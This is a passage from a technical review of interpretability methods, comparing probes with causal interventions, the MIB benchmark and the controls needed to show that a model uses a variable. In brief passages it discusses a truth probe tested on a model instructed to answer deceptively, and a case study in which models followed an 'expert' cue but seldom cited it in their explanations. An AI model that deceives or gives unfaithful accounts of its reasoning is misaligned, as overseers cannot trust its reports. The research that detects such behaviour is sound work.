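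A model can use a variable's value at one token position without using it at another where it is also readable. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". At the last token of the city's name, replacing only the part of the activation along the directions for the country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs, and replacing the whole activation did so in 85%. At the last token of the prompt, neither replacement had any effect, although a simple readout identified the country correctly 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 onward. Researchers often apply readers at the end of the prompt, where in this case a reader would identify the country correctly from a copy that the model did not use.

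Merin also tested two-step arithmetic, which is close to our example. The model must compute an intermediate result b from two digits, then add b to a third number k or subtract it from k. Answering directly, Qwen2.5-7B got 69% of random problems right. A probe at the last token of the prompt read b correctly in up to 58% of cases, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. But replacing the whole activation at that token did not change the answer.

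To test whether the model carried b forward at all, Merin paired problems with the same answer. For example, one problem might have k = 2 and b = 5, and the other k = 4 and b = 3, so both give 7. Transplanting b from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 7 to 2 + 3 = 5. Merin replaced the activations at all five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer, at every layer. The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the activations at the digit that differed produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs, so the test could detect such an effect.

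Qwen2.5-7B therefore did not carry b alone across those positions. It seems to have read the digits late and combined them close to the answer. On a second set of pairs with different answers, the model gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, so it may have carried a weak trace of the answer, or of b combined with k. A correct readout of 7 for (3 + 4) × 2 could likewise be a value that the model does not use. The results come from one model and single-digit problems, so other models may well carry the sum.

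The final answer itself can be readable and still lose. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined factual questions that models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters got wrong. In a substantial fraction of these failures, three different readers could pick out the correct answer's first token from the middle layers, in preference to other answers of the same type. The model writes that token only if its score z(a) in the final layer exceeds that of the strongest competitor b:

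M = z(a) − z(b)

When M is negative, the correct answer can be read from the activations, but the model doesn't write it. For most models, raising the final activation's component along the correct answer to the level typical of successful questions made the model choose the correct first token in most of the failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong.

Two studies from September 2026 tested the directions that probes use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied an existing probe for true and false statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activation into 16,384 features, then ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings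 shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

The researchers then removed equally large groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| Features removed | Main result | Average over five repeats | Rankings and tests on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 13% to 27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| On the probe's list only | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

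Removing the features that were only on the probe's list changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared features. The order of the three groups was the same in every test, but on separate data the gap between the first two was much smaller than in the main result. The researchers had selected the shared features partly for their effect on the output, so that effect is unsurprising. The more useful finding is that the size of a feature's weight in a probe is a poor guide to whether the model relies on that feature.

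In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight stages of training. Linear probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the first stage, with AUROCs of at least 0.99. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, adding the probe's direction to the activation had no more effect than adding a random direction. The effect was harmful in four others and positive in one. The single positive result may be a false alarm, since we would expect about two in 48 comparisons.

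Xun concludes that models represent variables long before they use them. However, the largest model's own output initially separated right from wrong answers hardly better than chance, so its early probe may have picked up something already obvious from the text. The null results also show only that the probe's direction had no effect, and a probe can find a poor direction for a value that the model does use.

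*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains how that can happen with ordinary least-squares probes. If the components of an activation are uncorrelated, the probe gives each one the weight

weight = covariance with the target / variance of the component

Suppose a component the model uses has a variance of 1 and a covariance with the target of 1, so its weight is 1. Another component, which the model doesn't use, has a variance of only 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001, so its weight is 10. This large weight barely affects the probe's readings, because the component is always close to zero, but the probe's direction now points mostly along the unused component. Ridge regression adds a constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.1, the weights become about 0.91 and 0.01, and the direction points mostly along the component the model uses. In the paper's experiments, least-squares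 probes could decode the target but failed under intervention, while ridge probes with a penalty chosen by intervention mostly succeeded.

Other studies support this caution. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of grammar, pushing activations along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but replacing whole activations had an effect at certain layers. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that probes could read many variables from a model that solves Sudoku and mazes, but removing the probes' directions had about as little effect as removing random ones. Given *Refit the Probe*, such a result cannot establish that the model ignores the variables, since they may remain encoded in other directions.

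### Scoring interventions in MIB

Most of the benchmarks described so far test whether a reader names the right value, but one of the two tracks of *MIB* tests whether a method can find a variable well enough to change it. The benchmark provides a causal model of the task, a set of prompts, and a counterfactual partner for each prompt. A method selects a location in the network and a way of splitting the activation there into features. The benchmark then replaces the chosen features in the original run with those from the partner's run and checks whether the output changes as the causal model predicts.

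One task states that a box is brown and asks for its colour, with four lettered options. The proposed variable is the position of the correct option. If "brown" is the fourth option in the original prompt and the correct colour is the second option in the partner prompt, copying the variable from the partner into the original should make the model choose the letter of the second option. Another task uses facts about cities and requires a method to change one attribute, such as the country, without changing others, such as the language.

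Distributed alignment search (DAS), which did best in the original comparison, looks for a small set of directions that works for such exchanges. If the rows of R are k directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, the edited activation is

h′ = h + Rᵀ(R s − R h)

where s is the activation from the partner prompt. DAS adjusts R until the edits give the predicted outputs as often as possible. A probe's training rewards it for reading the value, while the training of DAS rewards it for controlling the output.

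*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in the task, which was built on MIB, made significant further gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear ways of splitting the activation. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes an approach that learns its features without labels. The approach does consistently better than earlier unsupervised methods and is often competitive with supervised ones, but it still uses the benchmark's training examples to select the features that match the variable.

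MIB covers only variables that somebody proposed in advance. It also mainly tests models on tasks where they reach at least 75% accuracy, so it gives little information about tasks on which models often fail.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

The gains from nonlinear methods are hard to interpret. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complex. They also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights, which could not identify which person in a sentence receives an object. Interventions using these mappings still produced the predicted output 100% of the time.

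For example, a mapping could identify the whole prompt from the activation, look up the state and store it as a separate number. When we change that number from Texas to California, the reverse mapping can return an activation that makes the model say "Sacramento". The intervention succeeds every time, even if the model never represented the state, because the mapping itself looks up the state and chooses an activation that produces the right answer. Pimentel, a co-author, had made a similar point about powerful probes.

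The usual reply is to restrict the mapping. A mapping that can only rotate the activation and exchange a few coordinates, as in DAS, cannot look up states or construct a suitable activation for each prompt. Success then means that the model keeps the state in a simple form that its later layers can use. However, a linear mapping will miss a variable stored in a more complicated form, and Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

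A claim that a model uses a variable therefore depends on the kind of mapping allowed, just as a claim that the variable is decodable depends on the kind of reader. Researchers can at least fit the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is not evidence that the model uses the variable. A mapping should also work for states and phrasings that were not in its training data.

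### Edits that wake an unused pathway

Even a linear edit that produces exactly the predicted answer can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how this happens when the edited direction combines two others, one that varies with the value but doesn't affect the output, and one that could affect the output but normally stays constant whatever the value is.

Suppose an activation has two components, written (d, m). The first is +1 for Texas and −1 for California, and the rest of the model ignores it. The second is always 0 in normal runs, but the model would say "Austin" if it were positive and "Sacramento" if it were negative. The model actually gets its answer elsewhere. A researcher edits the direction halfway between the two, v = (1, 1)/√2, and sets the Texas activation's amount of v to that of the California activation:

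(1, 0) − √2 v = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The second component is now −1, and the model outputs "Sacramento". The experiment has forced a value into a pathway that was inactive in both original runs, even though the result looks like a perfect demonstration. A method such as DAS could find this direction because its training rewards any edit that gives the right output.

Replacing the whole activation with the true California activation, (−1, 0), leaves the second component at 0, so the answer does not change. If editing a few directions works but replacing the whole activation at the same place does not, the edit has probably activated an otherwise unused pathway. Merin's result for the city's last token passes this check, because replacing the whole activation there worked slightly more often than replacing the country alone.

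### What a claim about one variable needs

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard for claims of this kind. Each positive result must be compared with a control that repeats the procedure as closely as possible but contains no information about the variable:

specificity = effect of the real edit − effect of the control edit

The case study shows why the choice of control matters. Models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a statement that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested attributed them to the cue in at most 1.8% of cases. The case study examined whether the models nevertheless used their internal representation of the cue when generating their explanations.

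In the strongest case, a direction recovered the cue with an R² of 0.95, and editing it affected the explanation more than editing a random direction of similar geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh used the same procedure to fit a direction to scrambled cue labels, editing that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from how the procedure chooses directions rather than from the identity of the cue.

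For the claim that a model uses Texas to answer "Austin", the main alternatives and their controls would be:

| Alternative explanation | Control | Result that favours use of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Any edit of this size changes the answer | Random directions, with edits of the same measured size | "Sacramento" rarely appears |
| The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels | The same procedure with the states shuffled among the training prompts | "Sacramento" appears much less often |
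| The edit changes a copy of the word "Dallas" | Remove the directions for city names from the edit | "Sacramento" still appears |
| The edit carries the answer | Make the same edit when the prompt asks for the state's largest city | "Houston" becomes "Los Angeles" |
| The edit wakes an unused pathway | Replace the whole activation with one from a prompt about Fresno, in California | "Sacramento" still appears |

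No single row of the table is enough to show that the model uses the variable. Replacing the whole activation, for example, also brings in the word "Fresno" and anything else that differs between the prompts, so it cannot show that the state is responsible for a change in the answer. Controlling for copied words made a large difference in Merin's arithmetic experiments. An edit that left the copied digits in place changed the answer in 28% to 35% of pairs, while an edit that removed the copies and the answer's own directions changed it in 1% to 3%. The second edit also removed about half or more of the directions for the sub-answer, so its small effect does not prove that the model doesn't use the sub-answer.

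A negative result needs a positive control, a case where the same test should succeed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried to change a model's answer by steering along a probe's gradient, but classes the test as uninterpretable because its positive control failed. A positive control should also be as hard as the real case. Merin's edit worked well for countries, which Qwen2.5-7B represents strongly, but it might not detect a sum that the model represents much more weakly.

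Researchers should choose the layer and position before they see which interventions work, for the same reason as with readouts. Eftekharizadeh fixed these choices on separate data and analysed each test set once. If an edit fails its control, the standard deliberately treats the claim as "not established" rather than false, because the model could use the variable through another layer, another direction or a nonlinear form.

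Meeting the criterion is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the variable. A fourth model in the study met it on one measure, but the real and control edits had changed the activations by different amounts, and changing the cue had also changed whether it agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh reports that either of these could account for the result, and leaves open whether the explanation used the cue.
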